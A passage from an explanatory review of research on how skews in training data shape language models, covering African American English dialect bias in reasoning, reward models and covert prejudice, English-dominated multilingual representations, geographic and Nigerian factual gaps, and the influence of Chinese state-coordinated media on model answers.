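This result is not evidence of a fault, because a model that answered both versions equally well could still carry information about dialect. It needs some of that information to interpret "he be working" correctly, and the mixture formula implies that a good predictor will infer what kind of author wrote the text. The result would be worrying only if the same information also made the model less accurate or led it to rate the speaker less favorably, and the classifier cannot show whether it does.

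The next test compared training updates in base models. An update, or gradient, lists how much each parameter would change if the model trained on a given text. The updates from two versions of the same problem were less similar than those from two unrelated problems in standard English, although Yang had expected them to be similar. The table also gives results for standard texts with deliberately damaged spelling or capitalization.

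| Text compared with a standard English problem | Average similarity of updates |
|---|---|
| An unrelated standard English problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem with 5% extra characters | 0.47 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters missing | 0.36 |
| The same problem in African American English | 0.35 |
| The same problem with random capitals | 0.34 |
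| The same problem with alternating capitals | 0.29 |

Yang concludes that the dialect is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard text, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. Random capitals change no words, yet they alter the updates as much as the dialect does, so the measure responds strongly to a text's appearance. The dialect was harder for the base models to predict. Their average penalty per token was 0.56 higher, so they gave each token a probability about 1.75 times lower on average. But a text that is hard to predict may also give a model more to learn.

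On the same problems, the dialect lowered the models' accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while the damaged spelling, the odd capitals and translation into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.2 points. Odd spelling therefore does not explain the drop, and something about the dialect itself, such as its grammar or vocabulary, seems to make the problems harder for the models.

### Reward models

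A reward model learns from people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Developers use its scores to train other models, so its errors can spread to every model trained with them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. It used rule-based programs to convert the prompts and answers into African American English and counted how often each model still gave the better answer the higher score. Accuracy fell in all 17 models, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 12.

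Some of the errors concerned safety. Given a request in standard English for the PIN of a partner's phone, one reward model gave a refusal the higher score. When the same request omitted "is", as African American English allows, the model gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

All 17 models also scored replies in standard English above replies in the dialect, even when the prompt was in the dialect. This finding is weaker, because speakers had rated one conversion program's output as only moderately natural, and the models may have given lower scores to clumsy text. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models scored the standard versions higher, nine scored the dialect higher and two showed no clear difference. These texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models do not normally score, so neither test is conclusive.

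A reply in standard English is not necessarily a mistake, unlike giving away a PIN, which is an error in any dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Many speakers may want a model to understand their dialect without imitating it.

Yang also tested ten reward models, using the same correct answer with both versions of each question. The dialect had no consistent effect. On average, scores were higher for standard English questions in programming and for dialect questions in logic and planning, but all the differences were small. When the models scored single tokens, those found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher than those found only in standard texts. A penalty on particular dialect words therefore cannot explain the lower scores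 that dialect questions sometimes led to.

These differences probably matter less for training than the ranking errors do, because post-training usually compares several answers to the same prompt. If every answer to a question in the dialect loses half a point, their order stays the same and the model learns the same thing. A ranking error changes which answer the model learns to give.

Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the datasets used to train reward models, and they suggest this partly explains the lower accuracy. Reward models may also inherit the problem, because developers build them from pretrained language models.

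### What models associate with speakers

A language model can interpret a question correctly and still be biased against the person asking because of their dialect. Sociolinguists have studied this kind of prejudice in people since the 1960s with the matched-guise test, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects, often by the same speaker, and rate the speaker's character. If the content is the same, differences in the ratings must come from the way of speaking.

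Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test for language models. One set of texts consisted of 2,019 tweets in African American English and a standard version of each. The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of various adjectives as the next word. For an adjective x and n pairs of texts, the association with the dialect is

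q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [P(x | aᵢ) ÷ P(x | sᵢ)]

where aᵢ is the prompt containing the African American version of text i, and sᵢ is the prompt containing the standard version. A positive value means that the adjective is more probable after the dialect. A value of 0.18, for example, corresponds to a probability about 20% higher.

The study covered 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the newest from 2023. The adjectives the three older model families associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These were also among the most common stereotypes of African Americans in American surveys from 1933 and 1951. Neither misspelled text nor other dialects, such as Appalachian English, could explain the pattern.

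Dialect alone can also change a model's decisions. When asked to match speakers to jobs, the models most associated standard English with jobs such as professor and economist, and African American English with jobs such as cook and guard. They also judged imaginary trials in which, unlike in a real court, the only evidence was a text by the defendant. They chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. For defendants already found to have committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

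When a prompt named African Americans instead of quoting the dialect, the answers were far more positive. Hofmann and colleagues call the first kind of association overt and the second covert. They compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which was post-trained on human judgments. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the strongest overt associations rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The covert associations went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change too small to distinguish from chance. This comparison involves only one pair of models, but it fits the researchers' explanation that developers filter out overt racism and train models to avoid it, while their datasets contain few examples that would teach a model to treat two dialects equally.

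### Tests on newer models

Two studies from 2026 found covert associations in more recent models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-class model rate African American English and standard versions of the same tweets on 12 traits. All three rated the standard versions as more articulate and less rude. The differences were mostly small or moderate when a model rated one tweet at a time. They generally grew when it rated both versions side by side, as it might when ranking job applicants, and in DeepSeek-V3 they grew by about half.

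Naming the dialect in the prompt did not remove the difference in ratings, and often increased it when the two versions were rated side by side. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier study, but the two tests differ. Hofmann's overt prompts named a racial group and quoted no dialect, whereas these prompts included a tweet and labelled its dialect. Post-training could easily have taught a model to speak well of African Americans without changing how it rates their dialect. Training the Llama model further to rate both versions the same narrowed the gap on about half of the traits and widened it on others.

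*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports smaller effects in ten open-weight models. It measured the probability of adjectives that people might apply to a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Negative adjectives were about 17% more probable on average after sentences in African American English than after the standard versions. However, the differences were only modestly larger than those from changing "likes red" to "likes blue". Some opposites also became more probable together, including "dirty" and "clean" for roommates. Part of the measured effect therefore seems to be a general shift in probabilities caused by unusual text, which researchers who looked only at negative adjectives would mistake for prejudice.

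Neither study tested the most capable current models. The reasoning gap in GPT-5.5 shows that dialect still affects a recent commercial model, but it is not evidence of how that model judges speakers.

### Changing the concept directly

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* gives the best evidence that a learned concept of the dialect shapes what models write. The researchers gave six models the opening of a tweet in African American English and a choice of two continuations, one in the same dialect and one in standard English. The models tended to favour the standard one. The researchers then calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two dialects across 7,000 pairs of texts, and added it to the activity of four layers while the model was running. This moved the models towards continuations in African American English about twice as much as the best alternative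 did, among methods that included better prompts and further training.

The intervention added no text to the models' training, so they must already have learned a good deal about the dialect for it to work. Their preference for standard English is therefore at least partly a skewed default, which a developer can change without a new corpus. The preference may also be partly an artefact, because Google's Gemini model wrote the standard versions and language models tend to predict machine-written text easily. A model that continues a tweet in the dialect will not necessarily solve problems better or judge speakers more fairly.

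### Whether more text would close the gaps

None of these studies shows that the dialect's small share of the corpus causes the lower accuracy or the prejudice. Yang trained no models, so could not tell when in training the gap appears. Abdullah and Orji report a correlation of 0.92 between how hard a variety is for models to predict and how many negative associations it receives. But the calculation uses only four varieties, and one of them, standard American English, scores zero by definition. A language model also wrote the texts in the two Nigerian varieties, which may have made them easier to predict.

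Unfamiliarity explains the accuracy gap more convincingly than it explains the prejudice. In tests by Hofmann and colleagues, larger models predicted African American English better but showed more covert prejudice. If unfamiliarity caused the prejudice, larger models should have shown less of it. A more likely source is what other people write about speakers, including parodies of the dialect, which Hofmann and colleagues mention as one way stereotypes enter a corpus. A model completing "a person who says this tends to be" can draw on everything it has read about such people, whoever wrote it. More text by speakers might therefore improve models' understanding of the dialect without changing the prejudice much.

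In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tried adding text by training three small models further on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English, including Indian, Jamaican and Nigerian English. Before this training, the models scored 10 to 12 points lower on language tests converted into African American English than on the standard versions. After this training, scores were lower on both versions but had fallen more on the standard ones, so the gap narrowed to 8 to 9 points. Later training on ordinary example answers eliminated the gap in one model and left it at 5 and 7 points in the others. Painter and colleagues did not train a comparison model on 20 million tokens of standard English, so the dialect text may not have caused any of these changes.

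*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of Québec French, has a more suitable design because it can link a change in models' ability to a particular kind of text. It varies the proportions of formal and informal text in the training corpus and removes one genre at a time, then tests models on the dialect's grammar and expressions.

A similar experiment for African American English would train copies of one model on corpora of equal size. In the first set, writing by speakers of the dialect would replace 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the standard text, with the genre kept the same. A second set would receive the same amounts of lyrics and imitations of the dialect, and a third would receive standard text with altered spelling. The experiment would then test every copy on the paired reasoning problems and use a matched-guise test to measure prejudice. If the accuracy gap shrank steadily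 as speakers' writing increased, and shrank less in the other two sets, the dialect's share of the corpus would be a cause of the gap. If the prejudice stayed the same, the next step would be to retrain the copies without parodies and hostile writing about speakers.

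## English-dominated training and concepts shared across languages

English is the largest language in most general corpora. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that English pages made up 42.6% of Common Crawl in February 2026, followed by Russian (6.2%), German (5.8%), Japanese (5.7%), Chinese (5.0%), and Spanish and French (4.5% each). Another World Bank report estimates that 19% of the world's people speak English, so the language's share of the crawl is more than twice its share of speakers. Chinese has fewer pages than Japanese, despite having about ten times as many speakers. Arabic, with more than 400 million speakers, is not among the seven largest languages in the crawl.

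Estimates of each language's share of the web depend on how researchers count multilingual sites. W3Techs, in *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, which accounts for multilingual sites, puts English at 20% of web pages and Chinese at 19%. If the second estimate is right, the web holds far more Chinese text than Common Crawl collects. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data have always been biased towards English.

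Meta trained its 2023 model Llama 2 on a corpus even more English than the crawl, with text that was 89.7% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese.

Models also work less well in languages with little text. The World Bank reports that accuracy in 16 African languages is about 45 percentage points lower than in English and French, averaged over several models and kinds of task. It also cites a finding that ChatGPT recognised only 10–20% of sentences in Hausa, a language with 94 million speakers in Nigeria. The best models now handle Hausa better. In a November 2026 test of questions about Nigerian statistics, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answered 29% correctly in Hausa and 28% in English.

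English dominance could do more than lower a model's accuracy. Even if a model parses a question in Hausa perfectly, it could answer with ideas learned mainly from English-language authors. To test this, researchers have examined what models compute between receiving a question and answering it.

### Reading the middle layers as words

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a vector (a list of numbers) h for every token in the text. After the last layer, the model gives each token t in its vocabulary a probability proportional to e^(u_t·h), where u_t is a fixed vector for that token and u_t·h is large if the two vectors point in similar directions. A technique called the logit lens applies this final step to h from an earlier layer to find the word the model would produce if it stopped there.

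*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens on three sizes of Llama 2. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave *fleur* and left the translation blank. In other prompts, the model had to repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. The researchers chose words whose Chinese and English forms were each a single token so they could compare the two probabilities directly.

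In the largest version, which has 80 layers, no word stood out in the first 40. From layer 41 to layer 70, the most probable word was usually the English one, "flower". The Chinese word became more probable than the English one only in the last ten layers. The smaller versions showed the same pattern, as did tests in German, French and Russian. English was less dominant when the model only had to repeat a word.

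Wendler and colleagues conclude that the model works in concepts "that are biased toward English", rather than translating everything into English and back. Their reason is that most of the information in the middle layers had little to do with choosing the next word. On a scale where a typical token's own list scores 100%, h scored about 20% for its closeness to the vocabulary. The logit lens can't display the rest, which may include context and meaning that belong to no language. A concept that lies near the words for flower in every language appears through the lens as "flower" if the English word is the closest.

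In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. The English equivalent often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya it rarely did for small grammatical words such as "the". Aya, which was trained on 23 languages, had the lowest figure. This suggests that a more multilingual corpus weakens the effect, though the models also differ in size and design.

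Models trained mainly on other languages give stronger evidence that the corpus matters. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) found that models with heavy Japanese training use a mixture of Japanese and English in their middle layers. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) cites a similar result for a Chinese version of Llama, in which Chinese replaced English. English therefore has no special status in a language model beyond its large share of the training text.

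### Altering a concept in one language

The logit lens shows what a model's activity resembles, but not whether that activity affects the answer. To test this, researchers can steer the model, as in the experiment that pushed models towards African American English. To make a text more loving, for example, they add a multiple of this difference to h:

v = h(love) − h(hate)

If a concept is the same in every language, a vector for that concept should work equally well on French text whether it was computed from English or French sentences.

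Schut and colleagues tried this with 72 target words in English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They counted an attempt as successful if the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the target word. English vectors generally worked best, even compared with vectors from the language the model was writing in. The researchers infer that the models choose content words in a space centred on English.

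Another possible explanation is that English sentences give a cleaner measurement of a concept that all the languages share, because the models were trained on far more English text. The vectors for one concept in different languages were fairly similar, as we would expect if this were true, though each also contained a part specific to its language.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) separated language from content more carefully by using activation patching, which copies h from one run of a model into another. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, such as well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri. They then copied h for the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied h from a good run on a different sentence. Any effect that both patches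 produce can't depend on what the sentence means.

In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the results changed at three points:

- Around layer 16, a patch from a run that was translating into English switched the output to English. Between 68% and 94% of outputs ended up in English, and a patch from the wrong sentence worked just as well.
- At layer 17, the meaning of the sentence began to matter. The right sentence improved the translation, and the wrong one made it worse.
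- Only at layer 24 could a patch switch the output to a particular language other than English.

The same order appeared in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. English thus seems to be a default output language, which the model represents separately from the content and replaces later if necessary. This weakens the argument from the logit lens, because an English word in a middle layer may reflect that default and is poor evidence that the meaning comes from English-language authors.

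In a second experiment, Qian and Scherrer selected multiple-choice questions about short passages that the model usually answered wrongly in one language and correctly in another. When they copied h at layer 17 from the successful run into the run in the weaker language, accuracy in that language rose to 71%. Copying h from a different question gave 26%, about the same as guessing among four options. An answer worked out in one language is therefore usable in another, which helps explain how Llama 2 could handle Chinese after training on so little of it.

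These experiments all used small or medium-sized models whose internal activity outsiders can inspect. There is less evidence about commercial models. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites research that found language-neutral concepts in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, while *LinguaMap* (2026) cites research in which English was often the default internal representation. Both findings could be true, since a model can use the same concept for every language and still represent it in a way that is closest to English.

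### Whose weddings a shared concept describes

Most of these tests use words and questions that have the same answer in every language. For example, Schut and colleagues proposed that the model's activity for "the capital of Canada" is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for English, and that the Dutch version differs only in the second part. When they blended the activity for the two versions, the model answered correctly about as often as usual, and only the language of the answer changed. Sharing does no harm in this case because the correct answer is Ottawa in both languages.

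The word "wedding" also translates easily, but the events it describes differ. Suppose 5% of the weddings that English-language authors describe last more than a day, compared with 80% of those that authors in another language describe. Suppose also that English-language authors wrote 90% of the model's training text about weddings, and the other group wrote the rest. A model with a single concept of a wedding would give a 12.5% probability that a wedding lasts more than a day (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80%), whichever language the question is in. A model that distinguished between the two groups of authors would give 80% when asked in the second language.

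A real model may fall in between. If s is the weight of the single concept, then

answer = s × 12.5% + (1 − s) × 80%

An answer of 35% would imply that s is two thirds. The same reasoning applies to what counts as polite or fair. However, the calculation only works if someone has asked speakers of the second language about their weddings, because matching answers in the two languages could mean either that the speakers agree or that the model has merged their views.

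This ambiguity affects the results of a 2026 study. *Where meanings converge and diverge* used two embedding models to compare the relations among 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. Social and cultural concepts matched better across languages than concepts to do with nature and motion. People may organise social life in similar ways, or the models may have used social concepts from languages with more text to fill in those of languages with little. The relations could also match while the details differ. For example, "wedding" can be close to "family" and far from "river" in every language even if weddings last longer in some cultures than in others.

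Languages other than English can also supply concepts to languages with less training text. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) found that languages of the same family often have well-aligned concepts, even when one of them has relatively little text. According to the paper, a safety filter developed in English might partly work in Spanish or Portuguese, but less cleanly in more distant languages. A language with little text may therefore take much of its content from a related language with much more.

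*Double Trouble* (2026) compares separately trained models to test whether adding a second language to the training text changes how a model represents English concepts, such as whether a concept lies closer to "individual" or "collective". This design can separate the effect of the corpus from real agreement between people. Adding the second language caused detectable changes in the English concepts, which suggests that the content of shared concepts depends on the mix of languages in the corpus. The study does not score cultures or speakers, so it can't determine whether the altered concepts describe anyone more accurately.

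### Moral and cultural judgments across languages

Moral judgments offer a more direct test. If a model applied one set of English-language values everywhere, its judgments would be much the same in every language, whereas if it had learned each community's values separately, its judgments would vary to match them.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgments varied with the language of the question, with little sign of a common set of values behind them. But the judgments did not simply follow local values either. Wording about care affected them similarly in culturally distant languages. The models also chose actions more accurately in English than in other languages, so some of the variation may come from poorer understanding rather than local values. Another source of variation is state-controlled media, which can supply much of the text in some languages.

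*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) proposes varying the language of a moral question separately from the language in which the model reasons, to narrow down why its verdicts differ between languages. If a Chinese dilemma gets the same verdict whether the model reasons in Chinese or English, the difference from the English version arises when the model reads the question. If the verdict changes with the reasoning language, the difference arises while the model reasons.

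Models also tend to understate the differences between national cultures. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' descriptions of national cultures with reference scores on six dimensions. The models placed all the countries close to one another, near the middle of almost every scale, while the reference scores were markedly different. Applying English values to everyone would put the countries close together at the English-speaking end, so it does not seem to explain this pattern. A concept that averages many sources could explain it, but a model that avoids strong statements about any nation would produce the same pattern.

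*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* gives the clearest sign that cultural bias follows a model's internal language. When its models answered questions about a culture, the middle layers first produced answers biased towards the culture of the language they were using internally. Later layers can still change these answers. Where they do, the model must also have learned the local answer, so the skew is in which answer it produces by default.

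*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines three assumptions behind studies that give models questionnaires about values: that results reflect the model rather than the test's design, that a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model take a particular cultural perspective. It reports serious limitations, including results that changed with how the questions were presented. A survey that finds a model "more American than Japanese" may therefore give a different result if the wording changes slightly.

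This problem affects both the studies that support a skew and those that don't. On present evidence, models partly merge concepts across languages, and the training corpus influences the mixture. No one knows yet how much of a concept such as fairness comes from English-language authors, because no study has combined an intervention inside a model with answers collected from speakers of the languages concerned.

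### One language in 130 countries

Skew between regions remains even if everyone writes in English. Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, collected English tweets from around 927 airports in 130 countries. To keep topics roughly similar from place to place, they grouped the tweets into 86,000 samples, each with one tweet for each of the same 250 common words, such as "family" and "money".

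They then used perplexity to measure how well two families of models predicted each sample. Meta trained OPT on English alone, while an international research project trained BLOOM on 46 human languages. Perplexity is e raised to the average penalty per token, so a lower value means a better fit. The table gives some national averages, in standard deviations from the average over all samples.

| Country | OPT 2.7B | BLOOM 3B |
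|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |

Text by American and British writers was the easiest to predict, and text by writers in South and Southeast Asia was among the hardest. The two model families produced similar rankings, with correlations in the upper 0.80s, except for the smallest BLOOM model. Training on dozens of other languages evidently did not make BLOOM much better at the English of India or Malaysia.

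The history of English explains part of the pattern, since the fit was generally better in countries where English-speaking settlers had established the language. But both models predicted English from China better than English from India, where the language has had a much longer official role. Fit had no clear relationship with a country's population, its income per person, or the amount of international air travel from each airport. Fit also varied within countries, much more in India and Indonesia than in Britain.

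Dunn and colleagues regard this unpredictability as a reason to doubt that one model can serve all populations. It does make the skew hard to correct by weighting, because no simple national statistic shows which places need more weight. However, they did not know where the models' training text came from, so they could not test the most obvious explanation, the amount of text from each place. Some tweets may also be hard to predict because they contain local names or words from another language. The models are old and small, and a model that predicts a person's tweets poorly may still answer that person's questions correctly.

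### Facts about Nigeria

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) measured wrong answers directly and separated the language of a question from the country it is about. Native speakers of four languages used in Nigeria wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health statistics, such as the national fertility rate. The researchers asked eight models each question in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. They also adapted each question to ask about the United Kingdom and the United States.

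In English, the models answered about 50% of the questions correctly for the United States, 49% for the United Kingdom and 20% for Nigeria. The three strongest models scored 66–79% on the two rich countries, but no model exceeded 31% on Nigeria in any language. Switching the Nigerian questions from English to Yorùbá had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy by 9 points. Letting the models answer the Yorùbá questions in English recovered only about 2 of those points.

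Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly lack the Nigerian facts in every language. This is convincing for questions about Nigeria, but the questions about the other two countries show a second problem. Accuracy on those fell from about 50% in English to about 27% in Yorùbá, so the models often had a fact but could not produce it when asked in Yorùbá. Shared concepts help models use their knowledge in languages with little text, but here only about half of it transferred to Yorùbá.

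The researchers also argue that online prominence can't explain the gap, because the United States is much more prominent online than the United Kingdom but their scores are the same. This doesn't follow, because once a figure appears in the training text often enough for a model to learn it, more copies add little. Figures for both countries may be well past that point while those for Nigeria are not.

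The gaps in models' knowledge are in particular kinds of fact. When Afolabi and colleagues wrote English questions for all 54 African countries, their best model scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics, but 26% on statistics. A 2025 study, *Do You Know About My Nation?*, found that some models answered questions about India, China and Japan more accurately than questions about Germany or Spain, so factual knowledge does not simply favour the West. It also found that models answered questions about a country better in Western languages than in the country's own language.

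Missing facts should be easier to correct than a merged concept of fairness. A single official survey report contains the answers to 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions, and a developer could add it to the corpus or let the model look it up. No comparable document exists for what Nigerians consider fair or polite, so a developer would have to ask them or collect much more of their own writing in the languages they use.

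## State-controlled media in training data

A government that controls its country's newspapers can decide what thousands of pages on a subject will say, and anyone who crawls the web collects those pages with the rest. This skew can therefore be deliberate, unlike the lack of training text by home inspectors or speakers of African American English, which nobody planned. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of whether such control changes what models write, five about China and one comparing 37 other countries. The researchers accept that each result alone could have another explanation, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

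### Scripted news in a Chinese corpus

The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party and other central bodies sometimes direct newspapers to print government-scripted articles. In earlier work, members of the team identified 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that probably followed such scripts. The team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and shows users approved news. The team calls both sets state-coordinated media.

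The researchers looked for this text in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl with about 189 million Chinese documents. They listed every run of five words in each document and measured how much two lists overlapped. If no run occurs twice in the same document, the measure is

similarity = c ÷ √(a × b)

where a and b are the numbers of runs in the two documents and c is the number they share. A score of 0.2 counted as a match. Two documents with 500 runs each reach that score if they share 100. A web page with 2,000 runs that includes the whole of a 500-run article scores 0.5, so the method also finds articles pasted into longer pages. Two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying, either from one another or from a common source.

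About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched text from state-controlled media. By the same method, only 0.13% matched an article in Chinese Wikipedia, although the two sets of source texts were similar in size. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share matching state-controlled media ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the leader or institution. Documents about football or the weather matched about as often as documents in the corpus overall.

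A group of authors can therefore write very little of a corpus but much of its text on one subject. For a question about a party congress, the group's weight in the mixture formula depends mainly on its share of texts about party congresses, which can be far higher than its overall share of 1.64%.

Uniform wording strengthens the effect. Suppose that 24% of texts about a meeting describe it with the same scripted phrase, while the rest are split evenly among ten other phrases. Each of those ten appears in 7.6% of the texts, so a model that always selects the most likely continuation will write the scripted phrase every time, even though 76% of the texts don't contain it.

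### Copies that hide the author

Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents in the corpus. The sites with the most matches included those of the state news agency Xinhua, but also those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer, and a fiction site. Waight and colleagues probably missed some official sites, so the true share may be higher than 12.2%.

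Most matching pages repeat passages rather than whole articles, and many combine unrelated material. The researchers think this is mainly because standard official wording has spread across the Chinese internet. This makes the 1.64% harder to interpret, since a company that puts a party slogan on its website has written the rest of the page itself. It also means that a page's address doesn't reliably show who wrote its text. A developer who removed every known government and news site would keep about 88% of the matching pages.

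Copying also makes one author look like many. A language model learns from a slogan copied onto a factory's website much as it would if the factory's owner had thought of it independently. Deleting duplicate pages only partly solves this, because a copied paragraph can remain on an otherwise unique page.

The makers of the leading commercial models do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether those models could finish state-coordinated text from memory. They chose 1,000 twenty-word sequences that best distinguished state-coordinated text from other Chinese text, and 1,000 typical of the other text. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each sequence and counted a completion as memorised if changing less than 40% of its characters would produce the real ending. By this measure, the models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated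 sequences, at least as high a rate as for the other sequences.

Some of these phrases are lists of party slogans, such as the "Four Consciousnesses" and "Four Confidences". If a model can finish such a list, that proves the slogans were in its training data, but they appear on many kinds of page, so it doesn't prove that any particular newspaper was. The researchers therefore also tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely printed scripted articles, and the models reproduced some of those too.

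*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports higher rates for newer and larger models. However, the team told only the newer models to continue the text without comment, so the prompt may account for part of the increase.

### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained copies of Llama 2 13B further. This model had seen very little Chinese. Each copy received up to 64,000 examples from one of three sources:

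- scripted news articles;
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
- general Chinese web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, after the removal of pages that resembled state-coordinated media.

Every copy was then post-trained on the same 6,706 example answers, mostly in English, so that it could respond to questions. The base model used for comparison had the same post-training but none of the extra Chinese text. The researchers asked 144 questions about China in Chinese, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the copy's answer or the base model's was more favourable to the Chinese leader or institution in question. If the extra text had no effect, the copy would win half of the comparisons.

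After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons. Each example contained at most 512 tokens, so the training used no more than 3.3 million tokens. Training on unscripted news or web pages also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the base model and the copy trained on 64,000 web pages both said yes. The copy trained on unscripted news called the system a hybrid, and the copy trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

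The web pages control for the effect of training on any Chinese text. Chinese authors may write more favourably about China than English-language authors do, so any Chinese text could move a model trained on almost none in that direction. The unscripted articles control for subject, period and the general habits of newspapers under state control. Scripted news had a larger effect than either the web pages or the unscripted articles, so something in the scripts themselves must matter, such as their claims or their uniform wording.

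The matching was loose, though. A category such as local politics can include both a leader's speech and a dispute over a road, and the scripted articles may cover more speeches. The experiment also had no articles from a free press on the same events, so the difference between scripted and unscripted news measures only the effect of scripting, not how state control affects the newspapers' other articles.

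A win rate of 80% also measures how often the answers changed, not by how much, so a slight change in every answer could produce a high rate. When GPT-4o rated each answer separately instead of comparing two, the scripted copy still gave the most favourable answers.

Waight and colleagues don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. They trained the model on the news last, and later text tends to have more influence than earlier text. They also adjusted only a small set of added parameters, to save computing power. The results also depended on post-training, since translating its example answers into Chinese weakened the effect of all three sources. But the main result held when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B.

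The training also affected answers in other languages. The change was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles, and smaller in Korean. English answers also became more favourable, but less so.

### The same political question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from similar text, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. English is a useful baseline because it dominates most corpora and often serves as a model's internal pivot between languages. The researchers put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that raters could not tell which language each came from. Nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time.

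For 191 questions about other countries and their leaders, raters chose GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as the more favourable 52.8% of the time. This suggests that the model is not simply more generous in Chinese, but the average combines questions where raters mostly chose the Chinese answer with others where they mostly chose the English one. In a larger audit, with language models as judges, Chinese answers also tended to be more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

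The larger models in that audit showed a bigger difference between languages on questions about China. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The researchers also tested 952 questions that people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and all the models again answered more favourably in Chinese.

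One objection is that many Chinese people may approve of their government, so a favourable answer in Chinese might represent Chinese speakers fairly well if they are the target population. The audits can't rule this out, because they compare answers with each other, not with any group's opinions. The training experiment weakens the objection by showing that scripts move a model further than other Chinese text does.

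But censorship makes the objection hard to settle with any corpus, because a state that scripts favourable articles can also delete critical ones. The writers whose work survives then differ politically from those who kept silent or whose work the state deleted, so weighting the surviving text cannot correct the skew.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study covers countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Finland. In these countries, one government can influence much of what people write in the language. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models roughly 134 questions per country about its leaders, institutions and political system, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with scores from Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

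Answers in the national language favoured the country's government and institutions more where the press was less free. In the freest countries, the two Claude models gave similar answers in both languages, while the GPT models sometimes gave more critical answers in the national language.

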